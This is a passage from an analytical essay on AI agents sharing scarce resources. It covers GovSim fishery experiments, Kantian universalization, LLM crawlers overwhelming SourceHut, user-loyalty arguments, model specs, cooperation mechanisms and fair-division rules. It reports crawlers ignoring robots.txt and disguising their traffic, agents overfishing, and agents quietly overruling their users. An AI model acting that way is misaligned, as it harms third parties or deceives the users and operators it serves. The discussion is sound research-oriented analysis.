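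Piatti and colleagues tested universalization by adding one sentence to each agent's memory: "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink" the next month. F was the sustainable catch per agent, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. Excluding two cases that had already reached 12 months, the sentence raised average survival by four months and the average agent's yearly total by 29 units.

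Curvo and colleagues found the same pattern in the fishery, with large differences between models:

| Model | Months survived without the sentence | Months survived with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |

### A moral argument or a missing number?

The added sentence states only the first step of the argument, and it also gives the answer to the hardest calculation in the game. An agent that reads it doesn't have to work out how much the group can take and divide that by five. So the improvement might come from thinking about everyone, or just from knowing each agent's share.

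GPT-4o's catches suggest that the number accounts for much of the sentence's effect. In Curvo and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o never overfished, with or without the sentence, but its catch for the year rose from 71 tons per agent without it to 116 with it. Learning the true limit would lead a cautious agent to take more, but moral pressure against taking too much should not. GPT-4o-mini went from emptying the lake in the first month to catching 120 tons per agent with perfect equality, as one would expect if every agent took the amount given in its memory.

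But agents don't always need to be told the sustainable catch. Yuan and colleagues gave their agents a method, Theory of Scene, that doesn't include it. Each agent first works out whether the others are drawing on the same resource, and whether what one takes is gone for the rest. If so, it divides the resource into shares and takes the share matching its label (A0 to A4). With this method, the resource lasted 85.2% of the year instead of 26.5%, and the group's average total rose from 155 units to 400, out of a sustainable 600. When Yuan and colleagues left out the step about whether others were drawing on the same resource, the agents divided the whole stock instead of its yield, and the resource lasted only 58.1% of the year.

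None of this requires a moral motive, since an agent that wants a high income over many months has good reason to use a reliable figure for the sustainable catch. Two further versions of GovSim would separate the effect of that figure from the effect of universalization. In one, the memory would contain only the fact that 10 tons per agent is sustainable. In the other, each agent would have to work out for itself what would happen if everyone caught the amount it planned to catch. If the number alone helped as much as the full sentence, universalization would have added nothing.

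Until someone makes that comparison, the four-month gain is better evidence for telling agents the limit than for teaching them Kantian ethics. Telling them the limit also takes little effort wherever a trustworthy figure exists.

### Kantian equilibrium on the lake

The economist John Roemer turned universalization into a concept in game theory, and Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, applied it to GovSim's lake. Take a game in which all players have the same choices and the same payoffs, and let r(a) be what each player gets when everyone chooses action a. An action a* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if

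r(a*) ≥ r(a) for every action a

The action a* is the one each player would most like everyone to take. In a Nash equilibrium, the more common concept, no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

Nash and Kantian reasoning lead to different choices in a prisoner's dilemma. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' version, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both to defect. A Kantian player compares only the outcomes in which both players make the same choice, and cooperates because 3 is more than 1.

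Suppose four of the lake's five fishers each ask for 50 tons. The lake will be empty at the end of the month whatever the fifth does. If he asks for 10 tons, he gets at most 10, but if he asks for 50, he can expect about 20. When everyone asks for 50, nobody gains by asking for less, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A catch of 10 tons each is not an equilibrium if the others respond to overuse only by sharing the burden of refilling the lake, because a fisher who takes 11 then gains. A Nash equilibrium can also preserve the resource. The selfish households in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' energy benchmark sustained their reserve when their discount factor was 0.95.

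A Kantian fisher compares only outcomes in which everyone catches the same amount. If d is the monthly discount factor, a catch of 10 tons a month forever is worth 10 / (1 − d) to him, while his share from emptying the lake at once is 20 tons. He prefers to preserve the lake if d is above 0.5, the same condition as for a sole owner. Universalization removes the temptation to grab fish before the others do, but it doesn't make anyone more patient. If all five fishers had a discount factor of 0.4, the Kantian choice would be to empty the lake, unless "everyone" also included the people who will fish there later.

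Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the idea with simple Q-learning programs instead of language models. In Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each situation. An ordinary Q-learner updates its table after every try, whatever the other agents did. The researchers' variant, Kant-Q, updates only after months in which all agents asked for the same catch, so it learns only what happens when everyone does the same.

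Such months are rare. Five agents choosing at random among the eight permitted catches all match only once in 4,096 tries. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore gave the agents a common random seed, so that during training all of them tried the same catch at the same time. The table shows how five trained agents then fished from a full lake:

| Learning method | Average catch each agent asks for when the lake is full | Months survived | Tons per agent | Gini coefficient |
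|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, common seed | 10.0 | 12.0 | 120 | 0 |
| Kant-Q, separate choices | 26.2 | 5.4 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, own catch as reward | 48.4 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary Q-learning, group's average catch as reward | 9.4 | 12.0 | 113 | 0.30 |

Kant-Q with a common seed reached the same result with 200 agents. Rewarding agents for the group's average catch also preserved the lake, but the agents split the fish unequally because that reward depends only on the total catch. This row shows the best of three settings for how often the agents experimented during training. In the worst setting, they caught only 2 tons each all year.

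The common seed is a form of agreement made before the fishing starts. A company that runs a fleet of identical agents can easily arrange it, while rival companies would have to negotiate it. Identical agents also have a selfish reason to ask "what if everybody did that?" When five copies of one system face the same lake with the same instructions, each is likely to reason as the others do, so the answer is close to a prediction of what will happen. The households that drained the energy reserve were also copies of one model, so language models do not reliably draw that conclusion unaided.

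### When the limit is unknown

The agents in GovSim know the stock and the growth rule exactly. Kant-Q's agents have to discover the limit, but they get a million months of practice on a lake that keeps restarting. Real fishers can't learn by emptying their lake over and over.

Without a reliable limit, universalization can lead to disaster. Fishers who believe the stock is twice its real size can each sincerely accept an equal catch that empties the lake. They would do better to universalize a method for choosing the catch, such as each taking a fifth of what would be safe if the stock were at the low end of the estimate. If the estimate runs from 80 to 100 tons and the fishers want to leave 50, each takes 6 tons. If the lake holds 100, the group catches 20 tons less than it safely could that month.

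### When users' needs differ

Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that asking everyone to do the same thing stops being meaningful when the players are in different positions. For example, it is odd to ask every fisher to take 10 tons if one feeds a family of eight and another lives alone. For such cases, Roemer proposes asking whether anyone would want all players to change what they do by the same factor, or by the same amount.

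Suppose the five take 14, 6, 10, 10 and 10 tons. If everyone took 10% more, the fish stock would shrink, and if everyone took 10% less, they would all give up fish without any benefit. Nobody who is reasonably patient wants either change, so the division passes the test by equal factors. But a division of 30, 5, 5, 5 and 5 passes for the same reason. On the lake, the test determines how much the group should take, but not who should get it.

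A fisher can also universalize a rule about needs, such as "anyone with a large family may take 14 tons". This allows for differences, but an agent arguing for its user can exploit this by describing the exception so narrowly that only its user qualifies. "Anyone with my exact debts and my exact boat may take 30 tons" does little harm if everyone follows it, because it applies to only one person. The argument's third premise, that nobody has a special claim, is meant to prevent this, but deciding which claims are special requires a view of fair shares that universalization doesn't provide.

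### When others do not comply

If four boats keep taking 12 tons each, a fifth that takes only 10 won't save the lake's fish. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organisations, warns that agents built to respect a shared resource will quickly lose out to those that aren't. The framework therefore places the controls in shared governance rather than in each agent. Kant-Q itself neither detects nor punishes defectors, and it learns nothing from months in which one agent refuses to match the rest.

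In Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups, the lake's survival depended heavily on the number of overfishers. GPT-4o-mini typically took too much in the first month, then agreed to cut back once the others objected. With one such agent among four copies of DeepSeek-V3, the lake lasted 12 months in all three runs, partly because the DeepSeek agents took less than their share when the stock was low. With two, it lasted the year in only one run of three, and with three it always collapsed in the first month. The other model in the group mattered too. One GPT-4o-mini among four copies of GPT-4-turbo brought the average down to 3.7 months. The GPT-4o-mini agents overfished through poor judgement and were open to persuasion. Piatti and colleagues instead added a newcomer with orders to be greedy, and GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

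Universalization allows a fisher to stop limiting itself to 10 tons when the others are emptying the lake. "Take only your share as long as enough of the others do the same" is also a rule everyone could follow, and the lake would stay full if they did. An agent can follow this rule only if it can see what the others take. GovSim's mayor announces every catch, but the households in the energy experiment had no such information. Without it, a fisher can't tell whether the fish it leaves will still be there next month or will be caught by someone else.

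## Serving one user when many draw on the same resource

If a fisher asks his agent for one ton more than his share, the harm to him depends on how many other people fish the lake.

The fisher who caught 11 tons while the other four caught 10 each gained 0.6 tons overall, because he bore only a fifth of the two-ton loss the next month. If n fishers share that loss equally, each loses 2/n tons, so the net gain from an extra ton is 1 − 2/n tons.

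| Fishers on the lake | Tons he loses next month | His net gain, in tons | Net result for the group, in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.97 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.998 | −1 |

If one person's extra ton of fish causes a two-ton loss shared equally by everyone who fishes, the group ends up one ton behind, whatever its size. But the more people fish, the less of the loss falls on the person who caused it. If everyone takes an extra ton, each person gains one ton and loses two, however many people fish.

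Delay makes the loss bigger, because the missing fish would have bred. If nobody makes up the two tons in the first month, the lake is short of four tons in the second and eight in the third. Split among five fishers, that is a loss of 1.6 tons each, so the fisher who took the extra ton loses more than he gained. If the fishers leave well over 50 tons, the extra ton doesn't reduce anyone's later catch, since the lake would have filled up anyway. An agent that turns it down in that case deprives its user of a ton without benefiting anyone else.

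### Reasons to put the user first

The case for strict loyalty runs as follows:

1. The user chose the agent to pursue his interests and relies on it to do so.
2. If the agent holds back, others will take what it leaves.
3. Whoever runs the resource is responsible for setting limits.
4. So the agent should take as much for its user as it can get within those limits.

OpenAI's general approach to its models supports the first premise. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them. On the lake, an agent that quietly catches 8 tons because it considers 10 too many has overruled both its user and the group.

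A user can only give an agent authority that he has. A fisher who has agreed to a limit of 10 tons doesn't gain the right to catch 12 by using an agent. Some users also want less than the largest possible catch this month, so that there will be fish next year.

The second premise is true when the other fishers are emptying the lake anyway. When they keep to their limits, the fish he leaves survive and breed, but in a large group nearly all of the benefit still goes to other people. His restraint could leave him better off only if the others' restraint depends on it, which may well be the case among five neighbours who announce their catches but almost certainly isn't among a million anonymous users.

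The third premise works best when the operator can enforce the limit, which some operators cannot do. If a server refuses requests above an hourly quota, an agent can ask for everything its user is allowed without endangering the service.

### A code-hosting site and its crawlers

SourceHut is a small company that hosts software projects, including their code and its full history. All visitors share its servers, which can answer only so many requests at once. The company had published a robots.txt file setting out what automated visitors could fetch. Its terms of service, which the founder quotes in *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025), allowed automated collection for archives and open-access research.

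In early 2025, crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, flooded SourceHut with requests to collect text for training language models. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, DeVault (2025) reports that they ignored robots.txt and requested everything they could find, including pages that take the server a lot of work to produce. The requests came from tens of thousands of internet addresses, mostly home connections, and were labeled to look like ordinary visitors' requests. No address made more than one request in any period that SourceHut measured, so a limit per address would have stopped none of them.

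The site went down briefly dozens of times a week. DeVault spent between a fifth and all of his working time each week on defences. In March, SourceHut (2025) announced it had blocked several cloud providers, including Google's and Microsoft's. Customers whose programs ran there lost access even if they had done nothing wrong, and had to write in for an exception. A week later, SourceHut installed software that makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing problem before it shows a page, and said the matter was closed.

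Crawlers got past the usual defences again in December, according to SourceHut's *git.sr.ht disrupted by LLM crawler botnets* (2025). They did so once more the following June, and SourceHut had to switch off large parts of its web service to keep the rest running (SourceHut, 2026).

DeVault's account is angry and does not identify the companies behind the traffic. But Ryabitsev-Prime, who looks after servers for the Linux kernel project, wrote that DeVault was not making it up and that he too was usually busy fending off bots. The crawlers were collecting training data, so they differ from an assistant that runs errands for one person. Server capacity also recovers as soon as the crawling stops, unlike fish stocks.

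Even so, the episode is a serious problem for the third premise. SourceHut had set limits but could not enforce them against visitors who hid their identity, and its attempts hurt other customers. An agent can leave the limits to the operator only if it lets the operator enforce them, by identifying itself and stopping when told.

An agent can limit its use of a shared resource with little loss to its user. SourceHut asked the makers of automated tools to have them wait for a notification when a project changes instead of checking repeatedly, download only the changes instead of the whole project, and include a contact address. A program that follows these requests still gets its user the same code.

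### Reasons to limit loyalty

The clearest reason is harm to other people, who never agreed to lose fish so that this user could have more. But harm has to be measured against a baseline. Every use of something scarce leaves less for somebody, and if that alone counted as harm, an agent could hardly do anything. The baseline can be a rule the group has made or a limit the operator has published. If the rule allows 10 tons, the agent wrongs others only when it catches more than that.

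In a large group the harm is easy to overlook. If one fisher takes an extra ton from a lake shared by 1,000, each of them loses 2 kilograms of fish next month. Nobody will notice a loss that small, so an agent that counted only noticeable losses would ignore the group's total loss of two tons.

Future harm to the user is a weaker reason to limit his use when more people share the resource. In a group of five, he bears a fifth of the damage from his overuse. In a group of 1,000 he bears almost none, so an agent that tells him overuse will hurt him is misleading him. The reason is somewhat stronger if overuse could get him blocked.

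Finally, one model may act for thousands of users. Suppose m of the n fishers use the same model, and it takes one extra ton for each of them. Each gains a ton and loses 2m/n, so the net gain per user is

1 − 2m/n

Each user's net gain is negative once the model serves more than half of the fishers. If it serves 900 out of 1,000, overfishing for them leaves each one 0.8 tons worse off. But if it serves only 100, each user comes out 0.8 tons ahead, so this argument gives a model with a small market share no reason to avoid overuse.

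The argument also applies more to developers than to any single copy of the model. A copy that takes one more ton for its user does not cause the other copies to do the same, so the loss to its user is still only 2/n. The developer sets the default for all the copies at once, so it has to consider the full loss of 2m/n.

### When users copy whoever earns most

Hardin worried that restraint dies out because those who practise it lose to those who don't. The same could happen with AI agents, because users can switch to less restrained ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Their motivating example is an online service that many assistants call, each for a different user, and that slows down for everyone when too many call it heavily. The assistants act too fast for anyone to approve each request, so a user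 can choose only a general policy.

The researchers therefore had each model write a policy. They explained the rules of a game and asked for a strategy with either a Collective attitude (using the words altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial) or a Selfish one (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish). The model then turned its own strategy into a program. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each produced 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games. The programs run without the model, so Willis and colleagues could test groups of up to 256 players, and a developer could inspect a program before releasing it.

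In one of the games, players draw on a common resource for 20 rounds. With a stock of S and n players, each player takes either S/(2n), which counts as restraint, or twice that. What remains then regrows, up to the starting level. A full stock returns to full if everyone shows restraint, but if everyone takes double, it is gone after one round and never regrows. The players know the stock and how many of the others showed restraint in the last round, but not which ones, and they can't communicate.

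When the stock is full, a player who holds back earns 2 units a round, and one who takes double earns 4. If everyone holds back until the last round, when taking double is safe, each player earns 42 units in all. In the worst case, each earns 4. A player who also takes double in the first round, while the others hold back until the end, gains 2 units immediately. By the game's growth formula, he loses about 0.7 units of that gain in later rounds if the group has four players, but only about 0.03 if it has 64.

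Willis and colleagues first had each model's strategies play only among themselves. Groups of only Claude's or only GPT's Collective strategies did well at every size. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, but in groups of 64 even a wholly Collective group got only halfway from the worst possible result to the best, a weakness that a test with four agents would not have revealed.

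The next stage simulated imitation among 512 users, who started with different models and attitudes. After each set of games, every user looked at one other user, picked at random, and could copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if both had earned the same and higher if the other had earned more, up to 73%. A few users also changed at random. The table shows the results for the common-pool game after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. The last row is calculated from the game's payoffs.

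| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a Collective agent | 56% | 19% |
| Users with a Selfish agent | 44% | 81% |
| Welfare (worst possible = 0%, best = 100%) | 91% | 15% |
| Average units per player (worst 4, best 42) | 38.6 | 9.7 |

Small groups are more likely to consist entirely of Collective agents by chance. If half of the users have Collective agents, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only Collective agents. The members of these groups do well, and others copy them. This practically never happens in a group of 64, so Collective agents there play alongside Selfish ones that earn more. The two other games, which have no stock that regrows, also ended badly in groups of 64, with welfare of 4% and 23%.

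The attitude in the prompt only roughly predicts the outcome. When Willis and colleagues made users respond more strongly to differences in earnings, the share of Collective agents in groups of four fell to 12%, yet welfare rose to 94%. Most users had moved to Gemini's Selfish strategies, which do little damage in small groups. In groups of 64, the same change lowered welfare to 8%. The prompt's wording also mattered, since all three models' strategies for this game were closer to the Selfish strategies when written under the word "collective" than to those written under "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

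This evidence supports the loyalty argument's second premise, since restraint does lose out in large groups. But it also counts against the argument, because users who keep switching to the agent that earns more end up with about 10 units each when they could have had about 40, so loyalty to each user separately leaves all of them worse off.

The simulation is simplified. Its users can see what others earn, switch freely, and have no brand loyalty. It has only two levels of use, and the researchers ran small models with little reasoning. Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk rather than forecasts. That seems right, although the large gap between the group sizes persisted in every setting they tried.

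### Restraint the user knows about

An agent can take a middle position between strict loyalty and silent sacrifice. It keeps to the limit as long as enough of the others do, and tells its user that it is doing so and what the user gives up as a result. On the full lake, it would report that it is catching 10 tons and could have caught 12, but that the extra 2 would have reduced next month's catch by about 0.8 tons for the user and 3.2 tons for the other four fishers combined.

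The user can then correct the agent, for example if the group changed the limit last week or a neighbour has given him permission to fish her share. He can also do as he likes with his own 10 tons, but he can't waive the other fishers' claim to the rest. If he insists on 12, the agent should openly decline the last two tons instead of pretending that no more fish could be caught.

An agent that makes thousands of requests an hour can't report each one. It has to explain its policy at the start, and again if the policy begins to disadvantage the user much more than expected.

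An agent that keeps to the limit only "as long as everyone else does" can nearly always have an excuse to exceed it in a large group, even if most members comply. If each of the others keeps to the limit with a probability of 95%, three others will all comply 86% of the time, but 63 others only 4% of the time. It is better to require a certain share of the others to comply or, when the agent can't see what they take, to tie its own use to the remaining stock. Most strategies in Willis and colleagues' common-pool game seem to have set consumption mainly by the stock.

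The most serious objection to disclosure is that it lets users see which agents hold back and so speeds up the switching that ruins large groups. Secrecy would not prevent this for long, because users can compare catches, and it would give them good reason to distrust every agent. Still, disclosed restraint is unlikely to last in a competitive market unless rival agents face the same limit.

### Two developers' rules and one request

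Suppose a researcher wants the change logs of 500 projects from a small code-hosting site within the hour. Fetching them page by page takes 36,000 requests. The site asks automated visitors to identify themselves and make at most one request a second, so the job would take ten hours. She tells her agent to ignore the limit and spread the requests over many IP addresses so that the site won't notice.

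OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in its Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, starting with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care, another of the five values, includes attending to the people affected and following social and professional norms.

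The researcher wants only the logs, so an agent faithful to her intent should suggest downloading the 500 project histories directly instead of visiting pages. That takes far fewer requests and may remove the conflict.

If it doesn't, the Spec leaves some room for argument. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found that OpenAI had moved the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from root level, which users cannot override, to user level, where they can override it explicitly. He regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. Taken alone, the change would let the researcher accept a slower site on behalf of everyone else who uses it. But the values of harm minimization and care weigh against allowing this, since outages are a foreseeable result of the heavy traffic she is asking for. The most natural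 reading is that the agent should warn her and refuse to disguise the traffic. It is much less clear whether the agent may go slightly over the limit at a quiet hour if she insists.

The Spec does rule out the tempting solution of secretly working at the slow rate while letting the researcher believe the agent is hurrying. That would be close to what OpenAI warns against in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

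Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models, uses the standard of a conscientious professional, who works hard for a client but does not harm or deceive third parties on the client's behalf. When Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Here the third parties are the site's owner and its other visitors. Spreading the requests over many addresses is meant to deceive the owner, so Claude should refuse that part, tell the researcher so, and offer the direct download or the ten-hour job.

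Anthropic also points out that all copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so their choices are strongly correlated and their mistakes add up. This gives an agent reason to treat this request as one of many. A thousand such jobs would be noticed even if one researcher's 36,000 requests might not be.

Both sets of rules lead to much the same conduct for this request. They differ more over whether the user can tell the agent to disregard a burden on other people. Allowing this fits badly with Anthropic's professional standard but is harder to rule out under OpenAI's user-level principle. The site's published limit determines how many requests a second are too many, which general words such as "harm" can't do, so operators have good reason to publish a limit and agents to look for it.

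### Making restraint pay

Agents would need much less persuading to show restraint if it earned their users more than overuse did. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways to arrange this. They told six AI agents, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, to earn as many points as possible for themselves in four games where selfish play hurts the group, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Each game had two or three players.

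Without any help, nearly all the newer models defected nearly all the time. The researchers then added one of these mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and remember the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each round and see how they behaved before. In one version they also see how those partners' earlier partners behaved.
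- **Mediator.** Players can hand their decision to a third party, which acts for them by a published plan that depends on who else has done the same.
- **Contract.** Players agree in advance on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

The agents proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0% is what players earn when all defect and 100% is what they earn when all cooperate. The last column gives the results after models that earned more had gradually replaced those that earned less. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate these results for reputation.

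| Mechanism | Average result | After the better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, simple | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The last column shows almost the opposite of what Willis and colleagues found in large groups. In those groups, competition between agents eliminated cooperation when nothing protected it, but strengthened it once a mechanism made cooperation the more rewarding choice.

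A contract can make cooperation the better choice for each player in a prisoner's dilemma. In CoopEval's version, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose both sign a contract that requires a lone defector to give the other player 2 points. Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so each has a reason to cooperate without trusting the other or caring about the other's score.

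Contracts can also divide the gains unequally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, more than it would get from full cooperation, while Claude averaged only 56%, partly because it was sometimes too generous. An agent that bargains for a user can therefore get a poor result for that user even when the group does well.

None of the four games is a common-pool game. No stock carries over from one round to the next, so the results don't show whether agents could write a contract that copes with regrowth or an uncertain stock. Results from groups of two or three are also weak evidence about groups of 64. But the basic idea applies quite easily to the lake. One extra ton gains a fisher 1 − 2/n tons, which is always less than one. If he has to give the others one ton for every ton he takes over the limit, he loses fish by overfishing, no matter how many people share the lake.

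Reputation and contracts, however, work only if others can identify who took more than their share. The crawlers that accessed SourceHut came from tens of thousands of addresses and did not identify themselves.

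## Fair shares: rules for dividing what may be taken

The sustainable yield limits how much a group can take, but it doesn't determine who gets how much. If a full lake can yield 50 tons, five fishers with equal claims can take 10 tons each. Dividing it is harder when people want different amounts for different reasons.

### One catch, three claims

Suppose three fishers claim 10, 20 and 50 tons. The claims add up to 80 tons, 30 more than the lake can spare. Economists call this a bankruptcy problem, because a court faces the same question when a failed firm owes more than it owns. Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026), in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, define four classic solutions, none of which gives anyone more than they claimed:

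- **Equal awards.** Everyone gets the same amount, unless they claimed less. The first fisher gets his 10 tons, and the other two split the remaining 40.
- **Proportional division.** Everyone gets the same fraction of their claim, which here is 50/80, or 62.5%.
- **Equal losses.** Everyone gives up the same amount, unless they claimed less than that. Taking 10 tons off each claim covers the missing 30.
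- **The Talmud rule.** If there is enough to pay half of all the claims, everyone gets half of their own claim, and equal losses divides the rest. If there isn't, equal awards divides what there is, with half of each claim as the most anyone can get. Here the fishers first get 5, 10 and 25 tons, and the last 10 tons go to the largest claimant.

| Rule | Claim of 10 | Claim of 20 | Claim of 50 | Gini coefficient |
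|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Proportional | 6.25 | 12.5 | 31.25 | 0.33 |
| Talmud | 5 | 10 | 35 | 0.40 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0.53 |

Equal awards favours small claimants, equal losses favours large ones, and other rules fall in between. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) proposes one that gives everyone a fixed minimum and divides the rest in proportion to what each is still owed. With a minimum of 5 tons, the three fishers would get about 7.7, 13.1 and 29.2 tons.

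The Gini coefficient in the last column measures how unequal the shares are. For n people with shares x₁ to xₙ,

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × average share)

Under proportional division, the differences between the three shares are 6.25, 18.75 and 25 tons, which add up to 50. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 100. The denominator is 2 × 9 × 16.67, or 300, so the coefficient is 0.33. The coefficient is 0 when everyone gets the same share and 1 − 1/n when one person gets everything. That maximum is 0.67 for three people and is close to 1 only in large groups.

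A division with a low Gini coefficient can still be bad, because the coefficient does not measure what people need and is also low when everyone is equally poor.

### What can justify a claim

The arithmetic works whatever the claims are based on. Five kinds of rule are common, and each rests on a different idea of what entitles someone to a share.

**Equal shares** require the least information, because the allocator doesn't have to judge anyone's circumstances. Nobody made the fish in the lake, so no fisher starts with an obviously better claim than another. But equal shares ignore differences in need, and they give someone who never helps look after the lake as much as someone who does.

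**Shares in proportion to contribution** deal with the second problem. If some of the fishers pay for a hatchery, they have good reason to stop paying once the others get just as many of its fish. In Cox and colleagues' review of field evidence, proportionality was among the best-supported design principles. But people who have little can contribute little, so their shares shrink, leaving them with even less to contribute.

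**Shares by need** give fish to the people they help most, since a ton matters more to a hungry family than to a fisher who will sell it. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) distinguishes two versions. Under equity, everyone gets at least what they need, regardless of what others get. Under strict equity, everyone gets exactly what they need, as when a childcare subsidy covers each family's actual fees. Both versions require an allocator to find out what people need, but people can exaggerate their needs or create new ones, for instance by borrowing money for a bigger boat. Neither version works when the needs add up to more than the yield, so that case requires separate rules.

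**Seniority** serves users in the order in which they or their predecessors began using the resource. A farmer who plants an orchard can be sure newcomers won't take his water, and in a dry year everyone knows in advance who has to stop first. But the outcome depends entirely on the order. If the fisher who claims 50 tons came first, he takes the whole catch and the other two get nothing. If he came last, the shares are 10, 20 and 20.

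The Colorado River shows how hard this can be on latecomers. A 1968 federal law ranks the canal that supplies Phoenix and Tucson behind California's older rights. Under the federal plan for 2027 and 2028, Arizona loses 760,000 acre-feet of water a year, about 27% of its supply (ABC15, *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*, 2026). The cuts fall hardest on cities around Phoenix and Tucson (Hager, *None for Utah, but big cuts for Arizona*, 2026). California also loses water, although strict seniority would not require this while the canal is still running.

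**Price** leaves the decision to the users. The owner can auction the catch, as Alicante does with its water, or the group can give out quotas that people may sell. Suppose each of the three fishers gets a quota of 16.67 tons. The first needs only 10, so he sells 6.67 tons to the third, who ends up with 23.33. Both are better off, and no allocator had to check whether the third fisher really needed 50. A fisher who can sell what he doesn't use also has a reason to use less. But what people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their need, so a rich restaurant can outbid a poor family. With tradable quotas, the group also still needs another rule for dividing them fairly at the start.

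These rules suit different resources. It is natural to divide by contribution where users have to maintain something, by need where the resource keeps people alive, and by price where users are about equally rich and the goods are not essential. An allocator can also combine the rules, for example by reserving a minimum for everyone and auctioning the rest.

### Why claimants exaggerate

An allocator usually learns about claims from the claimants or their agents. Under every rule in the first table, making a bigger claim never reduces the claimant's share and often increases it. The next table shows how many tons a fisher gains by overstating his claim by 10 tons while the other two are honest.

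| Rule | True claim 10, claims 20 | True claim 20, claims 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | 6.67 | 0 |
| Proportional | 4.86 | 4.17 |
| Talmud | 5 | 5 |
| Equal losses | 6.67 | 5 |

Courts discourage exaggerated claims by demanding evidence and punishing fraud, but this makes honest claims more expensive too, because honest people also have to collect documents and pay lawyers. Zumer and colleagues found that everyone does best by claiming honestly if proving a true ton never costs more than the least that claiming one more ton can bring, and claiming a false ton never costs less than the most it can bring.

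Proportional division, the most widely used rule, meets this test only if true claims cost nothing to prove and each false ton costs at least a full ton to claim. A variant of the Talmud rule works for a much wider range of costs. When there is enough to go around, it guarantees each of n claimants 1/n of their claim, whereas the original rule guarantees half. Claimants then do best to be honest as long as proving a true ton costs at most 1/n tons and claiming a false one costs at least 1 − 1/n tons. Zumer and colleagues proved that no other reasonably smooth rule allows a wider range of costs.

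For the three fishers, that means up to a third of a ton for each true ton claimed and at least two thirds for each false one. But the rule is hard on the smallest claimant, since it would give the three 3.3, 8.3 and 38.3 tons. Its advantage also fades as the group grows. With 64 users, the limit for proving a true ton falls to a sixty-fourth of a ton.

Inspections are another way to discourage false claims. In *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, Ertemel (2026) asks which division rule needs the fewest inspections. In his model, everyone has the same documented claim, and some people have an additional claim that only an inspection can confirm. Suppose five fishers share 50 tons. Each can document a need for 6 tons, and four claim 8 more. Equal awards gives those four 11 tons each and the fifth 6 tons, so a fisher who needs only 6 tons gains 5 by lying. If a liar who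 is caught gets 6 tons and a penalty equivalent to 10 tons, inspecting each large claim with a probability of 5/(5 + 10), or one in three, cancels the expected gain from lying. With four large claims, that means 1.33 inspections on average.

Under proportional division, the fisher gains 5.73 tons by lying, and the allocator needs at least 1.46 inspections. Ertemel proved that when claims come in only two sizes, equal awards always needs the fewest inspections among rules that treat equal claims equally and distribute all the fish unless every claim is met. The saving is modest in this example. With the claims of 10, 20 and 50 tons, the smallest claimant can gain more by exaggerating under equal awards than under proportional division.

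The effort needed to make a claim matters especially when many AI agents draw on the same resource, because an agent can write a detailed and plausible account of its user's needs in seconds. An allocator can therefore rely more safely on records it can check, such as past use or the number of people in a household, than on descriptions of need.

### Four players and a pool that they must refill

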